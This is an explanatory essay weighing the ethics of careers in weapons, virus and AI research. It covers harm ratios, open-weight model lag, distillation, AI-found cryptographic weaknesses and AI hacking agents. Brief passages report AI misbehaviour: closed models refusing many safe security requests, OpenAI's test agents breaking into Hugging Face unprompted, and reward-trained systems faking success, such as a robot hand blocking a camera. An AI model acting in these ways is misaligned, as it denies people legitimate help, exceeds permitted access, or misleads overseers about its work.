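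A pandemic would be a side effect of Daniel's work, not a means, but its victims would not have consented. Under the strict wording of the third step, this is enough for him to refuse. The same wording would also rule out driving a bus, because bus drivers endanger pedestrians without asking them. 80,000 Hours presumably doesn't intend this, given its lower threshold for side effects, but it doesn't explain how that threshold fits with the third step. One difference between the cases is that pedestrians also benefit from buses, while people in poor countries would share fully in the risk of a laboratory pandemic and might be the last to receive any vaccine from the research.

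Daniel should probably turn down the job altering the virus and take the one with the hospital samples. The second job uses the same training, so he can decide this without settling the argument about accident rates.

### The exception for national security

80,000 Hours also says that nobody in a national security career can guarantee that they will never do very significant harm. It says such a career might still be justified, because it may offer chances to prevent a great deal of harm and the moral rules are complicated. A newer career review from the charity, *AI safety in national security*, describes jobs where people could push for safer military uses of AI. Its list of drawbacks includes "a real risk of doing harm", for example by making a dangerous system look legitimate. Applicants also need to be comfortable working alongside the military and serving American interests specifically.

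The tension is sharper in 80,000 Hours' advice on nuclear weapons, because the charity calls weapons development probably too harmful but also directs some readers to laboratories that do it. Hilton (2024), in *Nuclear weapons safety and security*, recommends a career reducing the risk of nuclear war, and the charity's *Where are all the nuclear experts?* places this among the highest-impact paths it has found. Hilton suggests working for Congress, the Defense Department or the National Nuclear Security Administration, which manages the American stockpile. He also mentions the national laboratories, but notes that most of their staff end up designing and maintaining warheads.

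The two pieces of advice are partly compatible, because Hilton's aim is to influence decisions about weapons, and he doesn't recommend warhead design as such. He usually advises against a military career because an officer who specialises in nuclear operations may spend 10 to 20 years learning to run missiles or submarines safely, with no say in policy.

One example is Franklin Miller, who joined the Defense Department as a young official. In 1981, Miller and a colleague, Gil Klinger, found that the war plans called for destroying as many targets as possible, while official guidance called for some restraint. They rewrote the guidance. Seven years later, Miller reviewed the targets again and found so much duplication that the United States could halve the number of strategic weapons it supposedly required. 80,000 Hours thinks this probably contributed substantially to the cuts of the 1990s.

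But Miller was still helping to plan attacks that could have killed millions of people. One of the review's own goals is to maintain deterrence without starting an arms race. Deterrence requires somebody to keep the warheads working, so a warhead designer could claim the national security exception. Other advice for engineers, based partly on the charity's research, is stricter. It recommends working on ways to verify arms-control agreements and avoiding work that improves either nuclear weapons or missile defences.

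The charity's estimates are too wide to show who deserves the exception. It puts the chance of nuclear war at 0.01 to 2 per cent a year. If a war would kill 50 million people, that means 5,000 to a million expected deaths a year. An official who cut the risk by one part in ten thousand would save an expected 0.5 to 100 lives a year. If the job were also expected to cause one death a year, it would fail the first step at the bottom of the range and reach the 100-to-1 threshold at the top.

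Anyone relying on this exception should at least be able to name a decision the job could affect and what would make them leave. Rotblat had a condition for leaving when he joined the Manhattan Project, and he left once he learned that Germany wasn't building a bomb.

### Laws, pledges and better jobs

A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum proposed a simpler rule: people should refuse any job that is illegal, or that would be illegal if people understood what it involved. Governments already ban some profitable activities because they harm others, so an applicant can rely on that judgement instead of estimating the harm alone. The second half of the rule covers cases where legislators are slow or the public is badly informed. The contributor expected that people who understood the trade-offs would ban both research into the pandemic potential of viruses and the building of very powerful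 AI.

Under this rule, Daniel should probably refuse to alter the virus. The American ban on federal funding fits the contributor's prediction, though privately funded work remains legal. Ruth could accept, because weapons research for a national government is legal nearly everywhere and the public knows it happens.

But the rule works badly for weapons. Voters have much less reason to ban a missile that will land in another country than a factory that poisons their own river, and the people most exposed to the missile usually have no vote where the engineers work. The rule does exclude secret programmes that break a treaty, such as the Soviet biological weapons programme. The rule's author also accepts that it is only a rough guide, since laws can be mistaken and some harmful activities are hard to ban without stopping useful ones.

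Scientists for Global Responsibility, a British membership organisation that campaigns for disarmament, mainly tries to interest people in non-military work. Its briefing *Scientists or soldiers?* (Langley, 2006) offers tips on avoiding military work and describes alternatives such as peace-building and cleaner energy. Avoiding military work took some effort, because nearly a third of public research funding was military, according to the group's *New ethical careers briefings tackle military and corporate involvement* (2006).

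The group's newer guide, *Globally Responsible Careers in STEM*, relates scientific and technical careers to the United Nations' development goals. It links arms control to better health and argues that excessive military spending harms economic growth. Whether a country gains by disarming depends on what its neighbours do, so these arguments won't persuade someone who expects an invasion. The guide's practical advice is useful even to people who reject its politics. For example, it lists design engineers and metallurgists, whom weapons companies also want, among the people who can help with clean energy.

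Some scientists would rather make a promise than calculate a job's harm. Those who take the Student Pugwash pledge, which UC Davis' *Some Pledges for Scientists and Engineers* reproduces, promise not to use their education "for any purpose intended to harm human beings or the environment". Because the pledge covers only intended harm, Ruth would break it by designing a missile, while Daniel could keep it. More than 100 engineering students at Stanford and elsewhere went further, according to Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers*, pledging to refuse work on "technologies of war" and to avoid technology companies that wouldn't reject military uses of their products.

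A pledge protects people from talking themselves into a job once they see the salary. It also prevents them from making an exception when one is justified, for instance if their country is under attack.

### What professional codes require

The *Code of Ethics for Engineers* requires members of the National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States to put the safety, health and welfare of the public first. They must also serve their employers faithfully and keep their secrets, except where the law or the code allows disclosure. The code doesn't mention weapons or define "the public". A better missile may protect the public if that means an engineer's fellow citizens, but if it means everyone, the engineer also has to consider the people near the target.

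While the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society for computing professionals, was revising its code of ethics, some respondents objected that the principle "Avoid harm" was inconsistent with military and police work, where some systems are meant to cause harm. *ACM Code of Ethics*, in Communications of the ACM, explains that the drafters changed the guidance in response. Under the final version, ACM (2018), people responsible for a system that intentionally causes harm must ensure that the harm is "ethically justified" and minimize all harm.

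The ACM's code of ethics permits some weapons work but leaves the people doing it, who are the most likely to be biased, to judge whether their reasons are good enough. The ACM provides worked cases to help. In one, security experts release a malicious program to destroy a web host that shelters criminals. The ACM finds this intentional harm consistent with its code, provided that the experts protect the host's innocent customers.

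ACM's *Case Study* of a fictional defence contractor reaches the opposite conclusion. The company makes robots for armies and police forces, and after protesters damage some of them, it adds facial recognition and then tear gas. When governments secretly ask for lethal versions and the company agrees, several engineers resign and plan to speak out. ACM judges the harm unjustified, partly because the weapons could hurt innocent people without due process. It also concludes that the engineers may break their confidentiality agreements but must accept the consequences, and that the company's lawsuit against them is justified.

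Most applicants can see without a code that secretly arming robots against protesters is wrong. Ruth's missile work is harder to judge, and the code gives her questions to consider but no answer. ACM describes the code as a basis for ethical decisions and "not an algorithm".

Neither society has much power to stop people from taking weapons jobs. Don Gotterbarn, who led the revision of the ACM's code, said in Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018) that the association had disciplined or expelled some members under its 1992 code, but not many. It now prefers to talk to people about how to repair the harm. The codes may be more useful to someone already working at a company, who can cite them when objecting to a particular design.

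### Whether 100 to 1 has any basis

80,000 Hours describes its figure of 100 as a "rough impression of the literature" and cites nothing for it. The idea behind the figure is threshold deontology, which many philosophers accept. On this view, it is wrong to harm an innocent person for a slightly better outcome, but some outcomes are bad enough that preventing them justifies the harm. Supporters of the view have never agreed on where that threshold is.

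The article's examples don't much narrow down how many lives must be at stake before killing one person to save them is permissible. Almost everyone refuses to kill one person to save five, and 80,000 Hours thinks most ethicists would agree to kill one to save 100,000. A threshold of 20, 100 or 10,000 would fit both judgements. Any exact threshold also has the odd result that adding one more person to those in danger can make a killing permissible.

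These examples also involve the certain death of a known victim, whereas most jobs impose small risks on many strangers. People accept far lower ratios for such risks, as when a government builds a road. A figure taken from thought experiments about killing may be roughly right for someone who designs a weapon for an unjust war, but it is much too strict for ordinary side effects. 80,000 Hours partly recognises this with its lower range of two to five.

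Another problem with ratios is that they depend on how people count gains and losses. In Ruth's example, the guidance prevents 50 deaths and causes ten, a ratio of five. Someone who subtracts the ten deaths first could describe it as saving 40 lives and killing nobody, and it would then pass any threshold, although the net effect is the same. It would be sensible to cancel gains against losses only when they fall on the same people, but the test has no such rule.

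The 100-to-1 standard is hard to apply to Oskar Schindler, whom 80,000 Hours gives as an example of a justified exception. He saved about 1,200 people, so he would meet the standard only if his factories caused no more than 12 deaths, and nobody knows how many people his munitions killed. If another owner would have produced more munitions, Schindler's counterfactual harm was negative and the ratio has no useful meaning. Few people think his decision depended on this calculation.

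A better argument for a high threshold is that people estimate these ratios badly. Suppose estimates are typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, with errors that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A job with an estimated ratio of 5 to 1 would have about a 24 per cent chance of doing net harm. The chance would be 16 per cent at 10 to 1 and about 2 per cent at 100 to 1. If the true ratios of the jobs people consider are also scattered around 1 to 1 by a factor of ten, the best guess for a job that looks like 100 to 1 would be only 10 to 1, and its chance of doing net harm would be about 8 per cent.

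On those assumptions, 100 is a reasonable safety margin, though 80,000 Hours doesn't defend it that way. It assumes in its figures that the applicant knows the size of the benefits and harms, and recommends extra caution on top. The margin should also depend on the quality of the evidence. An applicant could accept a lower ratio for a finance job, where economists have at least tried to measure the harm, than for a job like Daniel's, where experts' estimates of the risk can differ by a factor of more than 30 million.

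## Whether AI research carries the same risks

Both of the reasons that 80,000 Hours gave against weapons research could also apply to research on artificial intelligence (AI). Rivals and criminals might get hold of the results, and researchers might discover something that everybody would be better off not knowing. Most of the evidence concerns large language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of text, which can now write software, prove theorems and carry out long tasks on a computer. Capabilities research is work that makes these systems more able. The most advanced part of it happens at a few frontier AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

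### How an advance gets out

Ideas in AI spread through published papers. In 2017 eight Google researchers published the design of the transformer, the kind of neural network used in nearly every large language model since, and OpenAI used it for its GPT models. Staff who change employers also take unpublished knowledge with them, such as which expensive experiments failed. All eight of those Google researchers later left the company, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic.

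Thieves can take confidential files and trained models as well as ideas. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. Anyone who stole a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, would have the finished model. In late 2026 the Financial Times reported gaps in how OpenAI and Anthropic protect their advanced models from state spies, according to the Greek outlet To Thema.

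A rival can also learn from a model without breaking in. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains a weaker model to give similar ones. In 2023 a Stanford group spent less than $600 to make a small model a passable imitation of one of OpenAI's, using 52,000 examples generated by OpenAI's model. American companies forbid rivals to do this. But in November 2026 the chairmen of two US House committees alleged that Chinese developers had collected answers through fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

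Finally, a developer can put a model's weights online for anyone to download and run. The developer of such an open-weight model can't choose who uses it or take it back.

### A lead of about three months

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Earlier in the year Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had found an average lag of four months.

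The lag seems to be longer for hacking. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model released about four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 was about seven months behind. The institute considers the simulated attack weaker evidence because it covers fewer scenarios. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 at the level of closed models from six to seven months earlier.

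Developers can also tune a model for well-known tests, which would make it look closer to the leading models than it is. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months where the questions were public, but by eight to ten months where they were private.

Mozilla, which makes Firefox and advocates open models, estimated a lag of 4.4 months between open and closed models in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. It fitted trends to data from METR, a research non-profit that scores each model by the length of the tasks it can complete with 50% success, measured by how long they take humans. By Mozilla's estimate, that length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up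 in about 11 months. Imitation may account for some of their speed, though, and it helps less as the gap narrows.

The Soviet Union needed four years to match the American atomic bomb. In the earlier example of a weapon with a four-year lead, 20 years of shared possession cancelled the first owner's gain. If the lead were four months, 20 months of shared possession would cancel it.

A frontier company's researchers may also affect how soon open-weight copies arrive. Reaching the frontier a month sooner would bring open-weight models forward by a month too if their developers relied entirely on the leading companies' papers and model outputs, but would have no effect on their timing if those developers would have made the same progress alone. The allegations about distillation suggest some dependence, but nobody has measured how much.

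### American companies on Chinese models

The two House committees published their report on 20 November 2026, after a seven-month investigation of why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. They had begun by writing to Airbnb and Anysphere, maker of the Cursor coding tool, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and Anysphere built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The delivery company DoorDash had approved several families of Chinese models.

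The companies said they chose these models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. According to the report's figures, cited in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, the unit of text that developers pay for. In August, 60 per cent of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The committees thought such data could badly understate the total, because a company running a model on its own machines leaves no record on OpenRouter. But OpenRouter's customers shop around between models, so they may not be typical.

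The chairmen recommended banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work and removing them from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. A wider ban would be difficult. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks banning freely available models could conflict with the constitutional protection of speech, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk".

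Uren finds the report vague about what could go wrong. The committees warned that ordinary security checks might miss problems, but that is true of any AI system, and DoorDash already treats everything the models produce as untrusted. Uren sees a bigger danger in American laboratories losing the market. That would matter a great deal to the United States, but it wouldn't obviously harm the world, since customers elsewhere would get cheaper models.

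The committees object to Chinese developers learning from American models, but they also want a national programme to build American open-weight models, with "lawful access" to the leading closed models for training. Anyone in China could download the resulting models. This policy is reasonable if the main fear is dependence on a rival, but poor if it is the spread of dangerous abilities.

The spread of AI can bring benefits as well as harms. A missile design lets more people destroy things as it spreads, whereas a language model may help a few people carry out attacks but gives many more inexpensive help with programming or learning. The spread of an ordinary model could therefore do more good than harm. The case for worrying about spread is strongest for particular abilities, such as breaking into computers.

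### The weaknesses in cryptography

AI research can also lead to alarming discoveries by accident. In 2022 researchers reported that a model meant for discovering drugs could also propose toxic molecules. The most important case so far became known in December 2026 and concerns cryptography, the mathematics used to keep online messages and payments private and to verify who sent them.

In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said that while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics. They don't affect the American post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. Both companies promptly told the US government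 and consulted it about what to disclose. They plan to move their own systems to the newer standards by mid-2027, years ahead of schedule.

They did not name the affected algorithms, describe their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

Anthropic had been much more open in the summer. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which it published in July 2026, described an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affected a system in use. In November, Anthropic shared four papers on another branch of cryptography with outside experts and the government before publishing them. It withheld the details only in December, when the weaknesses were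 in cryptography that people rely on.

These discoveries were less accidental than the mousepox result, because the companies were testing what their models could do in cryptography. But the models are general-purpose, and the companies learned how dangerous this ability had become only by testing the finished systems, whereas a weapons designer usually has a much better idea of what the product is for.

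Automation could make such surprises more common. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) surveys systems that form hypotheses, run experiments and revise their beliefs, beginning with Adam, a robot that made new findings about yeast genes. King foresees thousands of AI scientists working together, and warns that they could link scientific reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions. People would then be drawing many more balls from Bostrom's urn, and machines would sometimes act on a discovery before anyone had reviewed it.

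### A harm and a warning

The companies' discovery is harmful because somebody can now steal the findings, and because attackers know there is something to find. Georgii Flerov inferred the existence of the Manhattan Project from the fact that papers had stopped appearing. Readers of the joint statement have more to go on, since they learn that the problem is mathematical, that AI can find it, and which standards are safe. Secrecy also works only while every team that makes the discovery keeps quiet, which is the difficulty behind the unilateralist's curse.

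Even small groups leak information. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz recounts how Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed on one of Anthropic's November papers, posted a hash of its title. A hash is a short code computed from a text that lets someone prove later that they knew the text. By the next morning somebody had worked out the title. That paper had no practical consequences for systems in use, but the same carelessness could have exposed a dangerous one.

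The discovery is also a warning, because a hostile government could have found the same weaknesses and told nobody. Defenders can now replace the affected systems, though how much this helps depends on how fast they do it.

Suppose that an attacker has a small, constant chance h of finding a weakness each year, and that the owner of a computer system will replace the weak cryptography in T years. The expected time for which the attacker can exploit the system is roughly:

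**hT²/2**

T has such a large effect because a longer delay gives the attacker more time both to find the weakness and to use it. A public warning makes T smaller and h larger. In the table, the owner would have needed four years without the warning.

| Years to replace the cryptography after the warning | Increase in h that would cancel the benefit |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 times |
| 1 | 16 times |
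| 2 | 4 times |
| 3 | 1.8 times |

The companies expect to finish within months, so they almost certainly gain from the warning. But a hospital that needs three years is worse off even if the news only doubles an attacker's chance. If the weaknesses affect encryption rather than signatures, nobody can protect messages an attacker has already recorded.

The American government seems to have worried more about the research itself. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their work on cryptography, according to AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a narrower request, to limit the work to small teams in close contact with the agency. The companies replied in their statement that slowing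 legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

This is the replaceability argument again, and here it has some evidence, because two companies separately made such discoveries within months of each other. But both have better models than almost anyone else. If other developers are three to seven months behind, a pause could still delay a hostile discovery by months, giving defenders valuable time to replace their systems. The strongest argument for continuing is that the companies need to know what a model can do before they release it.

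Outsiders can't easily judge any of this. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, Green (2026) explains that anyone can verify an attack that takes a few hours by running the code, but subtler results need expert attention even when a computer has checked the proof. The public has neither the code nor the proof for the December findings, though Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that the discovery was new and valid.

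Secrecy can also do harm. Rumours spread for about a week before Anthropic released its November papers, and the mathematician Elliot Glazer blamed the company for causing unnecessary panic over a result that was safe to publish. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, puts more of the blame on people who speculated before the papers came out. Five days later, the joint statement showed that there had been reason to worry, though not about the results in those papers.

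### When publishing helps defenders

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe offer a way to judge whether publishing research does more to help people misuse a technology or to help others prevent the misuse. Publication helps attackers only if they can apply the knowledge and would not have got it anyway. It helps defenders only if the knowledge is new to them, an effective defence is possible, and somebody will develop that defence and get it to the people at risk.

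Computer security usually does well on this test. Attackers often find software flaws on their own, and once a company learns of a flaw, it can send every customer a fix. Many security researchers therefore favour disclosing flaws after giving the company time to act. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers adopted this attitude without checking that it suits their field. If a paper makes it easier to fake a voice or a video, there is no equivalent fix for human hearing and eyesight. They conclude that the balance has to be worked out case by case.

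The cryptographic weaknesses fall in between, because a defence exists but takes years to reach everyone. The cryptographer Matthew Green argued in July that AI had become good at code-breaking at about the best possible time, because engineers were already moving to new methods (quoted in Willison, 2026).

AI is also weakening the case for openness in ordinary software. Firefox's developers publish corrections to its code before the corrected version reaches users, which shows attackers where the flaws are. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3 turned such corrections into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, before the updates reached users.

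How much a publication helps an attacker also depends on how close it comes to providing a working attack. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) had security experts grade demonstrations of software flaws from 1 to 4, with 4 needing the least work to turn into an attack. They then gave some of the demonstrations to AI models and asked for a complete attack. Grade 4 demonstrations raised one model's successes from 15 to 26 out of 27 tasks, while grade 3 demonstrations raised them from 14 to 17 out of 24. A researcher can often withhold a strong demonstration and warn defenders with a weaker one that still shows the flaw is real.

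### What researchers write about the risk

Many researchers who build attacking systems don't report taking such precautions. Happe and Cito's *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2026) reviewed 54 papers that presented AI agents for breaking into computer systems. Companies pay for this service to find their own weak points. Of the papers, 57 per cent recognised that the work was dual-use, 15 per cent reported concrete countermeasures, and four (7 per cent) explicitly weighed harm against benefit and gave a decision.

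The researchers were much better at protecting their own experiments. They described safeguards such as isolated networks or human approval of each step in 91 per cent of the papers. These stop an agent from attacking the wrong machine during the study, but they do nothing once somebody else has the agent. The researchers released their code in 39 per cent of the papers and printed the instructions that drive the attack in another 11 per cent. They gave defenders advice in just under a third of the papers, and most of it was generic. They acknowledged in only two papers that the same agent would become more dangerous as the language model inside it improved. This may be the most worrying omission, because the agent's code stays online while new models keep arriving.

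These figures cover only what people wrote. Some teams may have weighed the risks carefully and left that out for lack of space. Most of the papers also predate the rules that six leading security conferences set for 2026, which let organisers reject a paper that fails their ethics requirements. One of the conferences, USENIX Security, requires researchers to analyse harms and benefits and to list either their countermeasures or the risks they have not addressed.

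Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, doubt that better statements would change much. They think writing about ethics can replace acting on it, and propose giving institutions formal power to veto the transfer or military use of research. The veto would not cover publication, which is the easiest way for an attacker to get these agents.

### Developing protection first

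Bostrom has proposed speeding up protective technologies and holding back dangerous ones, so that the protection is ready first. He calls this differential technological development. The approach doesn't require anyone to abandon a technology for good, and it suggests what a scientist leaving a dangerous field could work on instead.

*Differential Technology Development* (Sandbrink et al., 2022) describes three kinds of protective technology. Safety technologies make a dangerous technology less dangerous, defensive technologies reduce the damage it can do, and substitutes provide its benefits with less risk. Post-quantum cryptography is a defensive technology and a good example of the value of this approach. The American standards agency published its first post-quantum standards in 2024, before anyone had a quantum computer powerful enough to make them necessary, and two years later they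 were found to protect against weaknesses that AI had discovered.

AI companies have adopted similar language. In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a letter saying that organisations had limited time to strengthen their defences against AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The signatories called this period "the defenders' window", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). Bostrom proposed slowing dangerous technologies as well as speeding up protective ones. Several of the signatories are doing only the second, because they are building the models that will end this period.

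Developers can give defenders more time by releasing a new model to them first. When OpenAI announced in September that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, it initially limited the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). If trusted defenders get a model two months before the public, and an open-weight model matches it six months after the public release, defenders have eight months to find and repair flaws before anybody can download the same ability without restrictions.

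Restrictions can also hinder defenders. Saebo and colleagues tested seven closed models. Five refused every risky request, but they also refused 28 to 62 per cent of the safe ones. The three open-weight models they tested rarely refused anything, and completed 59 to 64 per cent of the risky tasks that the researchers could check. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was hacked in July 2026, the leading closed models refused to help with critical parts of its defence, so its staff switched to open-weight models, which attackers can also use.

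It is also hard to know in advance which technologies are protective. A program that helps owners find and repair security flaws can help a thief find the same flaws. Its effect depends on who uses it first and how quickly the repairs spread. This proposal is therefore much easier to follow with vaccines or stronger ciphers than with general-purpose AI.

### Safety research that adds capability

Someone who worries about capabilities research might work on AI safety instead, but some of the best-known safety research has also made AI more useful and probably sped up its development. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind described in 2017.

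They wanted to train systems to do things that people can recognise but can't easily specify. A person looks at two attempts at a task and picks the better one. From many such choices, a second program called a reward model learns to give each attempt a score, r, so that the chance of a person preferring attempt A to attempt B is:

**1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))**

If A scores two points more than B, for example, the predicted chance that a person prefers A to B is 88 per cent. The system then practises to earn higher scores. The researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make.

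In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to language models. People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The trained models also followed instructions better and made things up less often. The method therefore improved safety, but it also increased usefulness by more than making the model over a hundred times larger did. That November OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in a similar way. Its success brought a great deal of money and competition into the field.

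Christiano defended the work in 2023, arguing that other people would soon have developed something similar and that later safety research needed simple methods like this one to build on. The first point is plausible, since the idea is fairly simple and companies could make a lot of money from it. But if companies would have developed the method anyway, safety researchers also deserve less credit for its benefits.

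The safety benefit is uncertain too. A system trained to win people's approval may learn to seem to do a task well without actually doing so. In one early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it moved between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding it. A language model could similarly learn to give answers that look right but contain mistakes people can't spot.

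If each extra year of preparation before very powerful AI arrives would lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, then safety research that brings such AI forward by six months is worth doing only if its results lower the risk by more than half a point. Nobody knows the real figures, but a researcher can still compare projects. A method that companies will adopt because it makes their products better needs a stronger justification than one that only detects when a model is misbehaving.

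Calling research "AI safety" does not reliably distinguish it from capabilities research. In *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues (2024) found that scores on many AI safety tests rise closely with models' general ability. Work that improves those scores could therefore be ordinary capabilities research labelled as safety work.

### Where the comparison with weapons fails

A language model has far more peaceful uses than a missile. Most of the people who make one intend no harm, so Forge's objection to supplying the means to harm doesn't apply to them as it does to a missile designer. The benefits to weigh against the harm are also larger, and they don't depend on deterrence. But the harmful abilities are harder to remove without losing useful ones. An engineer can leave the explosive out of a rocket and use it to launch satellites, but removing a model's ability to find flaws in software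 also stops it from repairing them.

Private investors pay for most AI research. Governments fund weapons research and usually control who may buy the results, while an AI company needs as many customers as it can get. In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Companies in that position have a reason to release their models quickly and widely. They also have reasons to avoid being blamed for a disaster, and OpenAI's limits on Astra suggest that these reasons sometimes outweigh the pressure to release.

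An AI model can be copied for almost nothing. Most of the labour in making an atomic bomb went into producing the uranium and plutonium, which Soviet spies couldn't copy. A model's weights, however, contain the results of its expensive training. The weights of Kimi K3, for example, are about 1.56 terabytes, which would take three and a half hours to download over an office connection of one gigabit per second.

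Mozilla's recommended set-up for running Kimi K3 needs at least 64 specialised chips. The best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the leading model on the index Mozilla used, so a lone attacker with one machine is further behind than the usual figures suggest. A government or a well-funded gang could buy or rent the hardware to run Kimi K3.

AI may also do harm that nobody intended. During an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's own agents compromised Hugging Face's systems without anybody directing them to, as Saebo and colleagues recount. OpenAI later said that it could have reacted sooner. The harm did not result from the technology spreading, because the agents had never left the company that made them. Keeping papers secret, guarding the weights and releasing models in stages protect against people who might misuse AI, but would not have prevented this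 break-in.

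## Jobs at AI companies and their military contracts

80,000 Hours thinks weapons development is probably too harmful for almost anyone to take up, but several of its career reviews suggest working at a frontier AI company. Its main advice about these employers is in a review published in June 2023 and substantially updated in August 2024. 80,000 Hours gives an overall recommendation of "it's complicated" there, and says that some of these jobs may be the best thing certain readers could do and that others could be extremely harmful.

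### A rule against speeding things up

The leading companies want to build AI that can do almost any intellectual work, and competition gives them a reason to hurry. Most of their employees help them move faster. Engineers do this directly by training larger models, while salespeople, recruiters and fundraisers do it indirectly, because a company that brings in more money can spend more on its next model. If nobody yet knows how to make such systems safe, faster progress leaves less time to find out.

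80,000 Hours finds this argument very powerful. Its rule of thumb is to avoid work if "a primary effect is to accelerate progress to transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It advises against general business and engineering jobs unless the applicant has great confidence in the company's leaders.

The case for joining starts with the minority of jobs meant to reduce the danger. Companies employ people to research alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend), to test models for dangerous abilities, and to protect the models' weights from theft. People in these jobs have better models and more computing power than they would elsewhere, and can talk to the colleagues who build the systems they are trying to make safe.

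A careful company might also improve the behaviour of its rivals. In 2023 Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy, which set out the safeguards it would need before going ahead with more dangerous models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar documents within a year, apparently influenced by Anthropic's. But a company has to stay near the front of the field to have this influence, so it must keep building the systems it is worried about.

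OpenAI's history gives some reason to doubt that safety staff can restrain their employer. Its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in autumn 2023, but he returned after employees threatened to leave, and the board was replaced. In spring 2024 several senior members of a team working on the control of very powerful AI resigned, complaining of a lack of support, and OpenAI then dissolved the team. The company had publicly promised the team a fifth of its computing power but had reportedly not provided it. Until May 2024, OpenAI also used financial pressure to make departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it.

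Some of the review's technical advice is now outdated. The review says that work done after a model's main training, such as fine-tuning, probably speeds up AI development less than making models bigger. The month after the update, OpenAI released o1, which owed much of its ability in mathematics and programming to reinforcement learning done after the main training. People who chose fine-tuning jobs to avoid speeding up AI development may therefore have contributed substantially to it.

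The charity also mentions two ways speed could reduce risk. The first is that if research slows down while the world's stock of chips keeps growing, progress could later come in a sudden jump. This argument is weaker than it looks, because chipmakers expand largely to meet demand from AI companies, so a slowdown in AI would probably slow the growth in chips as well. The second is that a responsible company that moves quickly might keep reckless ones out. This depends on picking the right company, which is hard for employees to judge because they tend to believe their own company is the responsible one.

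### Eleven anonymous replies

Before publishing the original review, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people it considered well informed whether someone worried about AI should take a job that makes AI more capable. Eleven answered, and 80,000 Hours published their replies in *Anonymous advice*. With so few respondents, the numbers on each side mean little, but the arguments are useful.

The strictest replies came from people who expected AI to destroy humanity by default. One of them argued that some safety problems take years to solve. Suppose a problem takes 20 years to solve without human-level AI to study and ten years with it, and humanity would have only five years after inventing such AI before somebody used it disastrously. Researchers could solve half the problem in those five years, so they would need ten years beforehand to solve the other half. If fewer than ten years remain before human-level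 AI, each year by which others hasten its arrival leaves another twentieth of the problem unsolved.

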